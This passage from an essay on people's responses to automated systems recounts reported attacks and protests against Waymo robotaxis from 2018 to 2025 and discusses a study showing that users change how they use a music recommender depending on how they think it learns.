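Some people go further than making a car wait and attack it. In *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, Romero (2018) reported in the *New York Times* on nearly two dozen attacks on Waymo's vehicles in Chandler, Arizona, over about two years. Attackers slashed a tyre and threw rocks. One man pointed a revolver at the safety driver in a passing van and told police he despised the cars because of Herzberg's death in nearby Tempe. A couple who tried to force the vans off the road said one had nearly hit their young son, and they objected to the company testing its cars on their streets.

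In San Francisco in 2023, activists placed traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, which made the cars stop. The activists were protesting against plans to let robotaxi companies expand, and complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car during Lunar New Year celebrations, and someone set it on fire with a firework. Some commentators attributed the attack to resentment of technology companies, though the crowd might simply have got out of hand.

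Protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymo cars in June 2025 during demonstrations against immigration raids. Commentators pointed out that police can ask for footage from the cars' cameras, and that an expensive driverless car is an obvious symbol of the technology industry. The cars are also easy targets because nobody is inside.

News reports are good evidence that these attacks happened but poor evidence of how common they are, because a burning car gets far more attention than thousands of uneventful trips. The attackers' motives are also uncertain, because accounts of them come from a few people who spoke to police or reporters, or from commentators who weren't there.

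Subject to that caution, the stated motives differ from the answers in the blame experiments. The man with the revolver was angry about a death, the couple about the testing near their home, and the activists about the companies' plans. None of them seems to have wanted to punish a car for what it had decided. People who rate a car's moral responsibility at 55 out of 100 in a survey may still direct their anger at the company when they act.

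### Steering a recommender

Users can change what a recommender system learns about them by changing how they use it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player that recommended songs. They told some participants that the recommendations were based mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that they were based mainly on how long participants listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second.

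Because the researchers assigned these accounts at random, the difference came from what people believed about the software, not from their taste in music. Cen and colleagues also varied what participants stood to gain from their choices, and the responses made it unlikely that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment can't show how often such beliefs affect people's choices at home, where they have less reason to think about the software.

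In a survey of the same participants, nearly half said that they adjusted their behaviour on real platforms to influence later recommendations. Some said they ignored things they liked because they didn't want to see too many similar ones. People may remember such tactics more readily than the hours they spent scrolling without a plan, so the effect on their feeds could be small.

This behaviour creates a problem for the designers. A recommender that treats every click as a sign of what someone likes will misread a person who avoids her favourite songs, or the man in debt if he clicks on garden tools to get rid of the loan adverts.

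The experiment with the music player also matters for blame, because it suggests that what people click on depends partly on how they think the software works. A company whose recommendations have done harm can say that the feed only reflects what the user chose to click on, which shifts responsibility from the people who designed the ranking to the user. But if the company never told its users how the software works, their clicks are a poor record of what they wanted, and the company is even less justified in using those clicks to excuse what it showed them.
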